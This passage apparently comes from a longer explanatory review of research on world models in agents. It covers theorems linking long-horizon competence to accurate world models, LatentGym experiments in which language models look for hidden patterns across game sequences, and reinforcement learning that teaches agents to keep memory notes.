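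Suppose a sticky fridge door opens on 70% of pulls. We give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left first, and then the door must open on at most $k$ of the next 100 pulls, or it can turn right first, and then the door must open on more than $k$. The first turn is in effect a bet on how often the door will open, so a competent robot will turn left if $k$ is 90 and right if $k$ is 50. If we try every value of $k$, we find that the robot switches from right to left at about 70. Its policy therefore contains the probability, even if nobody asked it for a prediction.

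Let $n$ be the largest number of stages in the goals the agent can handle. Let $\delta$ be its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, so that with $\delta = 0.1$ it succeeds at least 90% as often. If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat P$ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

$$|\hat P - P| \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the error for the fridge door is at most 6.8 percentage points when $n$ is 101 and 2.2 when $n$ is 1,001. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate models.

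The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment and always makes the same choice in the same situation. There must be finitely many states, the probabilities of moving between them must not change, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a kitchen where the robot can break the only milk bottle, because the robot could not get back to a state where the bottle is intact. The theorem does not establish whether the agent uses the model to plan.

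An agent that pursues only immediate results may have a world model, but it doesn't need one to succeed. If pulling a door is more likely to open it than pushing, an agent that wants it open at the next moment will pull, whether pulling works 90% of the time or 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can't even narrow down these probabilities from the choices of an agent with only immediate goals.

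The theorem applies however an agent was trained, so it would cover an agent trained on ratings if the ratings made it competent at enough long goals. But a chatbot that earns approval as soon as it has answered is closer to the agent with immediate goals. It has to predict how the shopper will react to its answer, but the theorem gives no reason to think it must also predict what happens when she gets the television home.

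Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn about things it can't observe. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents with incomplete observations and to agents that choose partly at random. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent has to know the probabilities to place its first bet well. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Ratings based on a photograph of the kitchen set a similar goal.

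*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also uses bets, but these are about what the agent will observe next, and the agent only has to perform well on average. Suppose one of two bets wins with probability 80% and the other with probability 20%. If an agent picks the worse bet with probability $w$, its success rate is lower than the best possible rate by a fraction $0.75w$ of that rate. An agent that falls short by 7.5% therefore picks the better bet 90% of the time. To do this when two histories call for different bets, the agent needs a memory that distinguishes them. But this applies only to distinctions that the tasks test. If no rating ever depends on how long the milk was out, the theorem doesn't require the robot to remember it.

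### A pattern across ten games

A language model's context window may already contain the whole history, so the difficulty is noticing what its parts have in common. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a set of text games. The model plays ten games in a row, linked by a hidden rule that it is never given. It can reread all the earlier games, but its weights don't change as it plays.

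In one game, the model has to find a whole number between 1 and 1,000. After each guess, a program reports whether the target is higher, lower or equal. A correct answer on guess $t$ earns $1 - 0.02t$. In one version, every target comes from the same three numbers, such as 592, 781 and 926.

For a player who doesn't know that the target is always one of three numbers, the best method is to keep halving the range, which takes at most ten guesses. In one sequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had found all three numbers by the end of the third game, but it still started each game by halving the full range and used 59 guesses in the last seven games. It would have needed only 13 if it had guessed 781, the middle number, first each time, because that guess either wins or shows which of the other two numbers is the target.

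GPT-4o started afresh even after a hint that the numbers might follow a pattern. This would have been reasonable if nothing had suggested that the games were related. Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing a version with a wider range, wrote before the tenth game that all the earlier targets had been between 1,461 and 2,278, but still guessed 5,365, the middle of the full range. In some other games, telling the models the rule made them do worse, sometimes because they followed it too rigidly and broke the game's other requirements. None of these three models is among the latest, and newer ones may do better.

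Mittal and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. One version played single games. The other played sequences of ten games and received one reward per sequence, equal to the sum of its ten scores. The table shows average totals, for which the maximum is 10 or slightly less. The last two columns are for a hidden rule that was absent from training.

| Game | Before training | Single games | Sequences | New rule, single games | New rule, sequences |
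|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.23 | 3.36 | 5.78 | 4.03 | 6.11 |
| Wordle | 2.54 | 3.26 | 6.23 | 3.07 | 5.07 |
| Mastermind | 4.32 | 5.12 | 7.13 | 3.48 | 4.29 |
| Hangman | 3.47 | 5.53 | 6.48 | 5.90 | 6.84 |
| Choosing the best candidate | 4.58 | 7.07 | 7.60 | 4.43 | 4.31 |
| Word ladder | 5.35 | 8.80 | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.35 |

Training on sequences helped most in number guessing and Wordle. It helped little in word ladder, where training on single games worked nearly as well. When the researchers trained a model on three kinds of game and tested it on a fourth, it scored 14% higher on average than before training. They did not compare this with training on single games, so the model may simply have become better at games in general.

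To separate gathering information from using it, Mittal and colleagues had one model play the first few games and another take over with the same record. In number guessing, the model trained on sequences earned 13% to 30% more from a given record than the model trained on single games. The records it produced were also more useful, but by a smaller margin of 1% to 17%. In hangman, gathering information mattered more. Reinforcement learning had therefore changed how the model used information already in the record. The researchers did not examine the model's activations, so we don't know how it represented the hidden rule.

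As in TIPS, the model had some help during training, because the prompt said that a pattern might exist. The model then learned from the reward to look for a pattern and use it, without being told what the pattern was.

### What the model reads between games

Mittal and colleagues also varied the feedback the model could read after each game. In one condition the feedback showed only how well the model had done, and in the other it also included the correct answer, even if the model had failed. They trained models on sequences from four kinds of game under each condition, then tested them under both.

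| Feedback in training | Tested with answers revealed | Tested with results only |
|---|---|---|
| Answers revealed | 8.94 | 8.43 |
| Results only | 9.04 | 8.90 |

Models that trained with the answers lost about half a point when the answers were removed, while models that trained without them lost much less. The difference in the first column is within the margin of error, but the difference in the second is probably real. One explanation is that models given the answers learned to rely on them, while the others had to learn to work out the pattern from their own attempts.

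The feedback here was text in the model's context window, and the reward that changed the model's weights was the same in both conditions, so the result isn't evidence that a thumbs up teaches more than an explanation. It is still relevant to approval, because a chatbot in use may get only a brief reaction from a user, and it may be poorly prepared for that if developers always show it the right answer in training.

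The reward was an exact score, calculated by a program with access to the target. A person could rate a whole sequence, such as how well an assistant had adapted to her over ten conversations. Such a rating would encourage the assistant to ask a question in the first conversation whose answer helps in the tenth. Separate ratings for each conversation could still teach it to use what it had already learned about her, as long as it could read the earlier conversations. LatentGym doesn't test this, because the model trained on single games had no earlier games to read.

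### Notes that outlast the context window

*ECHO* (2026) points out that in a long task, the useful observations may be spread over many tool calls and take up more space than the language model's context window has. The agent then can't reread everything, so like a recurrent network, it has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches agents to keep notes in ordinary files, which they can search and revise later in a task. Earlier systems often gave agents special memory tools, but file commands already appear in the code that language models learn from. After training, a 4-billion-parameter model had the highest average success rate across four test environments. It was also competitive with a 35-billion-parameter model on two other tests, one of software repair and one of machine learning.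 The result fits the pattern in which reward strengthens and combines skills from pretraining.

A follow-up, *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), adds more direct guidance by having a larger teacher model score the notes that a smaller model writes. In one example, the teacher compares notes that keep a requirement of the task with notes that leave it out, so the smaller model doesn't have to learn from a later reward that the omission mattered. But the teacher's scores are closer to labels on individual steps than to approval of the finished work.

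People's preferences are harder to record than a task's requirements, because approval is only partial evidence of them. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises existing memory systems for storing guesses about hidden states, such as what a user prefers, as if they were facts. If the robot's owner gives a thumbs up to an evening with fresh milk and a tidy counter, the robot might write down that she likes a tidy counter. A better note would list both the milk and the counter as possible reasons, with how likely each is. The robot could revise those likelihoods after an evening when the counter was tidy, the milk was sour and she was annoyed.
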